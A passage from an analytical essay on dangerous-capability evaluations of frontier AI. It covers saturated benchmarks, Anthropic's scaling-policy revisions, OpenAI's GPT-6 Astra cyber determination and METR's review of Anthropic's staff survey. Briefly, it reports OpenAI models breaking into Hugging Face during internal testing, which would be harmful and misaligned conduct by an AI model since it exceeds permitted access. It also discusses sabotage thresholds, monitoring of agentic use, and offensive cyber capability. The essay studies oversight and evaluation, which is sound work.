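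The Code doesn't require anyone to presume that a model has crossed a threshold, but saturation can have much the same effect. A developer can show a margin if its model scores 40% on a test where 80% would be worrying. If the model gets full marks, the developer has to show a margin through other evidence about the model or the strength of its safeguards.

### Anthropic's rule before 2026

Anthropic came closest to writing the presumption into its policy. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that each model was sufficiently far from the thresholds. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Staff had to set out the case in a Capability Report,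 which went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. The forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the passage.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It would upgrade to the ASL-3 safeguards and then check that the model did not need ASL-4.

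This partly did what Miotti and Wasil had asked for, since Anthropic now had to show that a model was below the threshold. But Anthropic also judged whether it had succeeded. If it failed, it could still release the model with stronger safeguards, whereas Miotti and Wasil wanted a failure to stop the project.

The check for ASL-4 created a problem that appeared later. In the policy, Anthropic had also pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If models saturated the ASL-4 tests too, Anthropic might be unable to rule out that a model needed safeguards it didn't know how to build. That uncertainty alone could have forced a pause, even if the model was probably below the threshold.

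### The 2026 rewrite

The February 2026 rewrite removed that possibility before it arose. Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results weren't enough to make a strong case that it was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

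Anthropic also changed its position on acting alone. Under version 2.2, it aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new policy rests on the view that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
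|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't show that a model is below a threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it | No equivalent general rule; regular Risk Reports discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required once a model reaches the threshold or Anthropic can't show that it is below | Maintained or strengthened, whatever competitors do |
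| A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Part of Anthropic's own commitments | A recommendation for the whole industry, which binds Anthropic only in certain scenarios |
| Pausing | Pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, subject to an escape clause | A promise to delay in two scenarios, and to "strongly consider" pausing in others |

Anthropic has promised a delay in two scenarios, both involving highly capable models, which it defines as those past its threshold for automating AI research. In one, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic must match them. If neither scenario applies, Anthropic can go ahead. When its case depends partly on the claim that its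 own models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

One threshold in the new policy still allows for uncertainty. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily in sensitive settings, and a system reaches it when it is "plausible" that the system could carry out catastrophic sabotage. If a developer can't rule out such sabotage, its system has probably already reached the threshold, so the developer doesn't need a separate presumption.

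Critics focused on the lost pledge to pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always presented such policies as a route to regulation, with escape clauses, and not as a plan for one company to stop alone.

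Williams and Freund trace the escape clauses to the first version of Anthropic's policy, which allowed for an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. The second version was looser and let Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They still prefer an honest change of policy to a pledge that Anthropic would not have kept, and they had already doubted that it would pause.

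For a developer with saturated tests, losing the presumption may matter more than losing the pledge to pause. A company can easily keep that pledge if it never concludes that its model is dangerous. The old presumption applied whenever Anthropic failed to show that a model was below a threshold, so no one had to admit that the model had crossed it. However, Anthropic has kept the protections that the presumption produced.

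### Objections to presuming

Presuming that the threshold is crossed burdens people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 filters, it accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate requests. If dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 of them but also blocks one in 1,000 of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests, more than 99% of all the requests it blocks. Most users would hardly notice, but a vaccine researcher might be blocked every day.

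Developers can reduce $C$ by narrowing the filters and exempting vetted researchers. Anthropic aimed to block extended help with weapons work and didn't try to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent. $C$ also includes staff time. Karnofsky was unsure whether making the filters robust had been worth all the effort, and worried that concentrating on the theft of model weights had drawn attention away from ordinary security work. These are good reasons to raise the estimate of $C$, but in the example $C$ could triple and the filters would still be worth having at 18%.

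Another objection is that nobody ever lifts a presumption. More than nine months after Anthropic provisionally applied its protections to Claude Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, and had been unable to show that the risk was low.

A presumption can be justified even if it lasts a long time. While the probability stays at 18% and the break-even point is 5%, the developer should keep the filters. If new evidence lowered the probability to 4%, there would be a case for removing them, but much of the cost of filters comes from building them. Running existing filters might cost only 0.4 units, which would lower the break-even point to 2%. The objection is stronger when a presumption restricts who can use a model, because the burden on users lasts as long as the restriction. A developer could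 respond by announcing in advance what evidence would end the presumption and when it will next review the decision.

The objection that thresholds lose their meaning is harder to answer. If a developer presumes that every new model has crossed the threshold, it no longer separates one model from another, and outsiders can't tell when the danger has actually arrived. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its precautionary decisions made a "weak external case" for industry-wide action. Karnofsky feared that slowing down unilaterally on such uncertain evidence would look like raising a false alarm.

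The filters work just as well whatever outsiders believe, so this is not a reason to release a model without them. But a presumption can't do everything people wanted from thresholds. A developer that wants governments to intervene will probably need to show that a model is dangerous, as Righetti assumed.

Presumptions can also distort the assessment. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed its higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A presumption strengthens this incentive when the required measures are expensive. The developer must pay for them unless it can rule the threshold out, so it may be tempted to rule it out on weak evidence.

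Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This doesn't show that the incentive affected the decision. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which included some of what it would have had to cover if the model had crossed the threshold.

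### "Reached" and "treated as reached"

The press confused presumptions with determinations in 2025, and the difference can also decide whether a company has kept its word.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that it had dropped the promise. Anthropic told him the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

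A reader commenting on the article was confused by Anthropic's distinction between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one it was treating as if it had, and asked whether this meant Anthropic had not technically broken its promise. If the promise took effect only when a model actually reached the level, a company could apply the safeguards provisionally for years without ever having to keep the promise.

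A presumption leaves open whether the model is above the threshold, so the developer still has reason to test. New evidence could lead it to remove the safeguards or confirm that they were necessary. Once the developer has determined that the model is above the threshold, it has no reason to keep testing for that threshold, though it may need to test for the next one. Announcements would be clearer if they stated the status of the finding separately from the safeguards. For instance, a developer could write that it has not determined whether a model has reached the threshold, is applying the safeguards anyway, and will reassess after it has the results of a particular trial. Any promise that depends on "reaching" a threshold should specify whether a presumption counts.

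### When the saturated test was only an alert

The case for presuming an immediate crossing is weaker if the saturated tests were designed to detect an alert threshold, since models are supposed to pass such tests early.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a checkpoint of this kind for AI research, which a model reached if it could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model below the checkpoint was also below the two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or come close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It would also publish an update on its progress and start testing for the full threshold, but it would not automatically treat the model as having crossed it. Before October 2024, the ability to survive and replicate autonomously had automatically triggered stronger safeguards.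 Anthropic then made this a checkpoint too, because it no longer thought that the ability, at the level it had in mind, called for ASL-3.

An alert threshold provides more reassurance if the developer knows how capable the previous model was. In the earlier example, the alert threshold was at 65, the real threshold was at 80, and models improved by about 15 points between assessments. Suppose the developer's test can't measure anything above 65. If the previous model scored 55 and the new one gets full marks, the new model is probably at about 70. The developer then has little reason to presume that the new model has crossed the real threshold, but good reason to have the safeguards ready before the next model, which will probably be at about 85.

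If the previous model also got full marks, the developer no longer has this reference point. That model might have been at 66 or 78, so the new one could be at 81 or 93. An alert that went off two models ago is no longer a reason to wait, and the developer again has to weigh the probability of a crossing against the cost of the safeguards.

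## The argument for building harder tests first

Many people respond to a saturated top tier by calling for harder tests first. A developer left with an 18% chance that its model is above the threshold would like a better estimate before it decides anything, and harder tests might supply one. If the model failed them, the developer could again argue that the model is below the threshold, and if it passed, sceptics would find the result harder to dismiss.

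A hard test can take months to build, and the call for harder tests doesn't cover what the developer should do with the model in the meantime.

### Before release or before safeguards

In one version of the proposal, the developer would keep the model from the public until it has built and run the new tests. If that takes six months, customers lose six months of use and the company loses revenue, but no outsider can misuse the model through the company's products. The delay doesn't remove every risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so a developer that delays a release still has to control the model on its own computers.

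The other version is that the developer should release the model with ordinary safeguards and add stronger ones only if harder tests show they are necessary. If those tests take six months to build, the public can spend those six months using a model that may be above the threshold. A developer that finds the stronger safeguards expensive also has little reason to build the tests quickly.

Both versions of the argument can be summarized as "we need better tests before we act", because "act" can mean either releasing the model or restricting it. If the new tests are never built, the model stays unreleased under the cautious version but stays on the market without the stronger safeguards under the other.

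A developer can also avoid the choice by applying the stronger safeguards immediately, releasing the model and continuing to test, as Anthropic planned to do with Claude Opus 4.

### A trial that would justify costly action

In 2024, Righetti gave the best-developed argument for harder tests. He warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test then available, while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify pausing development or locking down model weights. Developers were making each test a little harder than the last, without a clear plan for reaching one that would be conclusive.

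He proposed instead that experts and decision-makers first agree on what result would justify very costly measures, and then design a test that could produce it. His "gold standard" for biology is a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, perhaps three months, and access to a secure laboratory set up like a garage lab. They would have to find a method, buy the equipment and learn the practical skills on their own, and anyone who succeeded would win a substantial prize.

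The trial is designed to answer the usual objections. The control group shows whether the AI made the difference. Participants do everything themselves, so the hard part isn't left out, and the prize gives them some of an attacker's motivation. To keep the trial safe, Righetti suggests a defective virus, an expert supervisor, and a trusted team working with law enforcement for the most dangerous steps.

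He demands so much because strong measures burden people who would have benefited from the model, as well as the company. Anyone who imposes those burdens should be able to justify them to reasonable people who doubt the danger is real.

Agreeing on the pass mark beforehand matters as much as making the trial realistic. On one virology task, Opus 4 passed the mark for ruling in ASL-3, but Anthropic didn't rule it in. Anthropic may have been right, but a mark that a developer can set aside after seeing the score won't settle a dispute. Righetti concedes that people would argue about whether a 5% success rate among novices is scary enough to warrant drastic action, or whether it would take 50%. He thinks it would be bad news if novices did well both with and without a model, but safeguards on models would do little about it because people wouldn't need the models to succeed.

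A gold-standard trial is much better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than at showing that it hasn't. If the AI group succeeded far more often than the control group, it would be hard to deny that the model gives dangerous help. A null result would be as hard to interpret as the Active Site trial's, and would probably take at least as long to get.

### What a harder test is worth

In the running example, 98 of the 548 models that saturated the existing tests, or 18%, were above the threshold. Suppose the developer builds a harder test that 90% of models above the threshold would pass, but only 10% of those below it.

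Then 88 of the 98 models above the threshold would pass, and so would 45 of the 450 below it. Of the 133 models that passed, 66% would be above the threshold, compared with about 2% (10 models) of the 415 that failed. Before testing, the developer's chance of seeing a pass is about one in four.

The new test is useful for a decision only if a pass or a failure would change that decision. The break-even probabilities in the earlier example were 5% for content filters, 20% for restricting the model to vetted customers and 50% for a halt, so only the filters were worthwhile at 18%. A pass would justify any one of the three, and a failure would justify removing the filters. The developer should adopt a measure with a break-even probability of 1% without waiting for the test, since even a failure would leave the probability at 2%.

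Whether to wait is a separate question. Suppose the test takes six months, and the costs and harms in the example are spread evenly over a year of public use. The filters cost 1 unit a year and avert 20 units of harm if the model is above the threshold:

| Policy over the year | Expected benefit of the filters, minus their cost |
|---|---|
| Filters all year, no harder test | 2.6 |
| No filters for six months, then follow the test result | 1.5 |
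| Filters immediately, then follow the test result | 2.8 |

By waiting, the developer gives up 1.3 units of net benefit in the first six months. The test result then adds only 0.2 units in the second six months by improving the developer's decision. The best policy is to apply the filters without waiting and still build the test, provided that the test costs less than 0.2 units or helps with other decisions.

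For a halt, however, the developer loses nothing by waiting for the test result, because it wouldn't halt at 18% anyway. The test might show that a halt is worthwhile, and in this example that possibility is worth about 0.4 units over the remaining six months.

So a developer should usually apply the less burdensome safeguards immediately and use harder tests to decide about the more burdensome ones. This is consistent with Righetti's argument, since he wanted a gold standard to justify measures such as pausing, and filters need much less justification. The time a test takes also matters. If the result came within a week, the loss from waiting without filters would be only about 0.05 units, and few people would object to the wait.

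### The price of a longer test

Early in 2026, a METR researcher estimated what it would take to add fifty tasks to METR's suite that each take a person 32 hours. To compare a model with people, METR needs people to do the tasks too. Two attempts at each task would take specialists more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

A company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a million dollars. Delay is harder to avoid, because the company has to find specialists, wait for them to finish and fix faulty tasks. The researcher worried that models would saturate some benchmarks before anyone had finished building them. At the current rate of progress, the researcher thought, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

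The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that by May 2026, AISI researchers thought the newest models were beginning to exceed the limits of the institute's tests.

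The institute then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre for five months to build Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's computer network. Unlike the institute's earlier simulations, it had no deliberately planted route to the goal. The institute expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. The median run cost about $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

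Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved the simulation in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A setup error made the test somewhat easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no login credentials.

Five months of work therefore produced a test that could set an upper limit on Sol's abilities but not on those of either Astra model. The work was still useful, because the contrast with Sol is good evidence of new ability. But anyone who had postponed safeguards until Zero Energy was ready would have waited five months for a result that warranted those safeguards.

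### How late a warning can come

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, the mathematical model of testing mentioned earlier, gives a way to think about gaps in a set of tests. The paper places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where evaluators have more and better tests. Evaluators take the highest level at which they have caught a model succeeding as their estimate of how dangerous it is. If the threshold is at $y^*$, the model's true level is $y$ and the detection rate at level $u$ is $r(u)$, the chance that they have not yet noticed the crossing is

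$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The more testing there is between the threshold and the model's true level, the smaller this chance becomes.

Suppose the threshold is at 5 and the detection rate is 0.5 across the whole scale. By the time models reach level 10, the chance that evaluators have missed the crossing is $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, because nobody has built good tests for the greater dangers, the chance is $e^{-0.9}$, or about 41%. The paper's figures are close to these, at just under 10% and about 40%. Tests with four times the detection rate below level 6 would lower the 41% to about 10%.

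If the threshold lies above the level at which testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%, however good the easier tests are. This case most closely resembles a saturated top tier, because the developer has many tests that its model passes and almost none near the threshold.

The paper recommends splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for much greater dangers. Evaluators who build only the first kind will fall behind if progress speeds up, but if they build only the second, they won't see models approaching the more dangerous level. Delay makes both problems worse, because evaluators have to do the same work in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

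The numbers are only illustrative. The model assumes that tests never raise false alarms, and detection rates for real evaluations proved hard to work out. The model is more useful as an argument for starting early than for estimating how late any particular developer will be.

Starting early helps only if warning signs appear before the dangerous capability does. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that developers who rely on these signs assume the gap will be large enough. Nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap will be, or whether there will be one. The signs and the dangerous capability might appear together if they depend on the same underlying improvement. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that no one can currently give a robust justification for the assumption, and they propose that regulators stop development when a developer can't justify the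 assumptions behind its tests.

The results on Zero Energy look like the kind of jump that worries them. Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, always failed, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, always succeeded. However, a jump in the score can exaggerate a jump in ability. If a task has 20 steps and a model has a 70% chance of completing each, it will finish the task less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about four times in five. Testers who record only complete successes may not see this improvement until it has happened, but they can see it earlier if they also record how far the model gets.

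### How the series of tests can end

Another objection is that if a developer must build a harder test whenever its model saturates the last one, a model that keeps improving will never receive a determination. The UK institute already plans a harder version of Zero Energy, with stronger barriers between parts of the network and a second starting position outside it.

The developer can resolve its uncertainty before the series of tests ends. In the example, a pass on the harder test raised the probability to 66%. If the model passed another test of the same quality that didn't share the first one's weaknesses, the probability would rise to 95%. A third test could then hardly change any decision, and a developer that still insisted on one would be using it as an excuse.

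The series can also end because the model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example from biology. The Critical threshold there covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the engineering without human intervention. OpenAI had used three biological design tests for this threshold. It retired two and added three based on unpublished laboratory results, so that models could not have memorised the answers. Astra fell short of the mark on all four tests now in use. On one, which asks models to predict how changes to a protein affect its function, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60.

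OpenAI retired the two old tests because they were flawed. Astra hadn't saturated either of them, scoring close to zero on one and 11% on the other. In one test, a variable's name revealed to some versions of the model how many correct answers to look for. The other graded answers against a computer model's predictions instead of real experiments. Replacing a flawed test can therefore be as important as replacing an easy one.

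These failures let OpenAI argue again that its model lacks a capability, but the argument holds only if the pass marks are set at the right level. OpenAI says that setting them is difficult and that the current ones are preliminary. It chose the marks for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If a model could reach the Critical threshold while scoring 0.40 on the protein test, failing that test would be weak evidence that a model is below the threshold.

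Astra exceeded the marks on three of four biology tests, after OpenAI counted refusals as successes, and OpenAI thinks two of those tests may be saturated. As a precaution, it continues to treat the model as having reached the lower High threshold, and says further laboratory studies could change this.

A series of tests can end in a third way, when a test is so close to the threshold's wording that there is little room to dispute that a model that passes it has crossed the threshold. OpenAI reached its determination on Astra's cyber capability in roughly this way.

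### GPT-6 Astra: restrictions before the determination

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI had not released the model, so the immediate risks were that someone might steal it or it might cause harm during training and testing.

OpenAI imposed restrictions immediately, while testing continued. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring all agentic use of Astra for signs of dangerous behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that public release would wait for more testing and security work.

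These measures took a lot of computing power and delayed work on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. A significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but that pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, so not all of it should be attributed to the presumption about Astra.

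OpenAI had already retired the tests it used for High cyber capability because models had saturated them. Astra then got a perfect score on one of the harder replacements, ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in a component of web browsers. It did so even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI had good reason to suspect that memory had inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one. OpenAI therefore assembled the set of 20 flaws mentioned earlier, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On these, Astra still did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

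The new set showed that memory didn't explain Astra's advantage over Sol, but it wasn't a harder test, and it still consisted of known flaws. To see whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws, as the threshold requires, OpenAI's security experts set it to work on widely used software with strong protections. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

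In the browser assessment, Astra's first success took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system assessment, it succeeded within 12 hours. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold.

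Astra had not saturated the whole top tier. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a larger test of building attacks from known flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It also solved only 10 of 22 challenges in an internal test of breaking through software barriers like those in OpenAI's own systems, while Sol solved one. Once experts had seen Astra do something close to what the threshold describes, a developer could have cited these scores only as weak evidence that it was below the threshold, because a model can attack many real systems without being able to solve every challenge.

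The case supports presuming that the threshold has been crossed while continuing to test. If OpenAI had waited for the determination before restricting Astra, a model it later found to be above the threshold would have spent 25 days under weaker controls. If OpenAI had presumed that the threshold was crossed and stopped testing, it would have had a much weaker justification for continuing to restrict the model. The restrictions also have a downside for the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that they will prevent some businesses and agencies from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems.

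This is only one case, though, and because the further tests confirmed the presumption, it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have lifted the restrictions if the experts had found nothing. The tests were also unusually quick, because experts can safely try a model on real software in a laboratory. In biology, the most convincing test is a months-long trial with novices, so a presumption would have to stay in place much longer before anyone could confirm or remove it.

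### Outside evidence on Astra's capability

OpenAI's determination relied heavily on work by its own staff, who withheld the product names and attack details so that others couldn't repeat the attacks. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important results directly.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, provides partial support. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems. But it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, Elite.

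This fits poorly with a threshold worded in terms of hardened systems. The two sets of testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and they worked under different conditions. OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and run up to 64 helper agents at once, whereas Irregular's tests had no access to the public internet. One of the successful browser attacks in Irregular's tests was against a version with an important protection switched off. A reader in September who trusted only outside evidence could reasonably have concluded that Astra was a large advance on Sol but remained unsure whether it met the Critical threshold.

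Irregular's results also show how hard it is to design a test of a chosen difficulty. Astra solved 39% of the challenges labelled Hard but only 30% of those labelled Medium, and Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. The labels were predictions of difficulty, and on most of the scale they did not match the models' results. A developer that commissions harder tests can't be sure they will be harder for its model until it runs them.

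The Zero Energy test provided stronger confirmation later in 2026. Drawing on the UK institute's statement, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test environments and thought it supported OpenAI's assessment that both models meet the Critical threshold.

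The institute's test also had limits. The models started inside the simulated network, with their cyber safeguards off, and faced automated defences but no security staff. A real attacker would have to get in first and then avoid security staff. The institute's support is valuable because it comes from a government body that didn't build the model, but it arrived after OpenAI had released Astra, so anyone deciding in August whether to restrict the model had to do so without it.

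## Ruling a threshold out on other evidence after the tests are saturated

With Astra, OpenAI used evidence beyond its saturated tests to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold. Developers have more often used such evidence, such as staff opinion or a comparison with an earlier model, to argue that a model is below a threshold, while granting that its test scores can no longer show this. This is legitimate in principle, because a threshold describes a capability, and a test is only one way to learn about a capability. But the other evidence has to show that the model lacks the capability, as a failed test would have done.

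Anthropic took this route with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and published enough detail for outsiders to check most of the steps.

### The tests that Claude Opus 4.6 passed

Anthropic had to decide about two thresholds. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic tested the first mainly with machine-learning tasks, most of which stood for somewhere between a few hours and 40 hours of an expert's work:

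| Task | Mark | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times, or 427 times with experimental scaffolding |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Build scaffolding that improves a weaker model's score | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | 22 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or lower | 5.86 |
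| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of test cases | 98% of the basic cases, 66% of the complex ones |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.61 |

Anthropic called most of these tests saturated and planned to drop them. Several were not saturated in the stricter sense, since a better model could score well above 0.61 on the research projects, for example. But Anthropic had set the marks so that a model below them was clearly below the threshold. Opus 4.6 was no longer below most of the marks, so those tests could no longer rule the threshold out.

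Opus 4.6 failed the hard forecasting task and the complex compiler cases, but Anthropic did not base its finding on those failures. They would rule the threshold out only if any model able to replace an entry-level researcher would have passed, and a new researcher might well struggle with a compiler problem that takes an expert 40 hours.

Opus 4.6 also did well on the biology tests. It was the first Claude model to pass the lower mark on all six computational tasks about analysing and engineering pathogens, most of which Opus 4 had clearly failed nine months earlier. It scored 60% on the creative biology questions, compared with 14% for biology PhDs who tried some of them. Anthropic said its automated tests for CBRN-4 were largely saturated, and turned to uplift trials and expert opinion.

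Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so it had none to rule out. Opus 4.6 solved 93% of the challenges Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, on a single attempt, and all of them given 30 attempts. It scored 66% on a harder benchmark, CyberGym. Anthropic declared all its current cyber tests saturated, although the model still failed many of the most advanced tasks. Anthropic responded by adding faster detection of misuse and preparing to block malicious traffic in real time.

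### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's automated tests were no longer in use, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff for its finding on AI research. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

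Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers had been hard to reconcile with their view of the threshold. For example, one kind of respondent thought the model could replace a researcher but not handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the result as none of 16.

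The staff also said the model had trouble managing week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity, revising its plans when new information came in, and weighing the organisation's priorities. They estimated that it made them about two and a half times as productive on average, and the median estimate was twice as productive.

Even if the result really had been none of 16, and the 16 were a random sample, it would be compatible with as many as 17% of all technical staff thinking that the model could replace a researcher. A larger survey would narrow that range but would still measure opinion, and a model that could do the job only with tools nobody had built yet might look inadequate to everyone who used it. This was a real possibility, because Opus 4.6 more than doubled its best result on one task when Anthropic gave it experimental scaffolding.

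Other evidence in the system card is better suited to ruling the threshold out. Anthropic looked at how its staff used the model and found that it failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A model that fails such tasks cannot fully automate the job, at least with its current tools. Anthropic gave this evidence one paragraph, with no figures or examples.

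### Outside reviews of the finding

Anthropic argued in a Risk Report that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it "inadequate". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

Most of METR's criticism concerned the survey. The lowest option respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would have ticked that box, and Anthropic would have reported unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. But in the earlier example, content filters were worth having at any probability above 5%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in any percentage.

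METR also learned that one of the five respondents Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question about the threshold. The accurate result was therefore that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the Risk Report.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. But contacting only the people with worrying answers can distort a result even without pressure. If some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so corrections could only make the result less worrying. The survey's wording may have biased answers in the same direction, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

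METR raised two further objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. Its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge that effect accurately. It also pointed out that AI might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. Progress could then speed up enormously without any researcher's job being fully automated.

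METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own measurements of the model's time horizon. By the time METR finished the review in late April, the public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had come to a similar view of the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. He thought the model was very likely below the thresholds, but said he would have been much less sure if he had seen only the card. He relied on METR's results and on an assumption that Opus 4.5 was not a big jump from its predecessors. Anthropic had planned to treat its staff survey on Opus 4.5 as reassuring if most staff thought the model could not replace a junior researcher and most put their speed-up below threefold. Greenblatt objected that if even a quarter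 thought it could replace one, that would be substantial evidence that it had crossed the threshold. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of 16 staff (31%) initially gave answers of that kind.

He recommended building tasks that take a person a week or two, and said it would also be reasonable for Anthropic to admit that it was making its best guess and no longer offering much assurance. Such an admission would have been more accurate than a formal determination, though a reader could have inferred it from the system card, where Anthropic wrote that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that the margin to the threshold was unclear.

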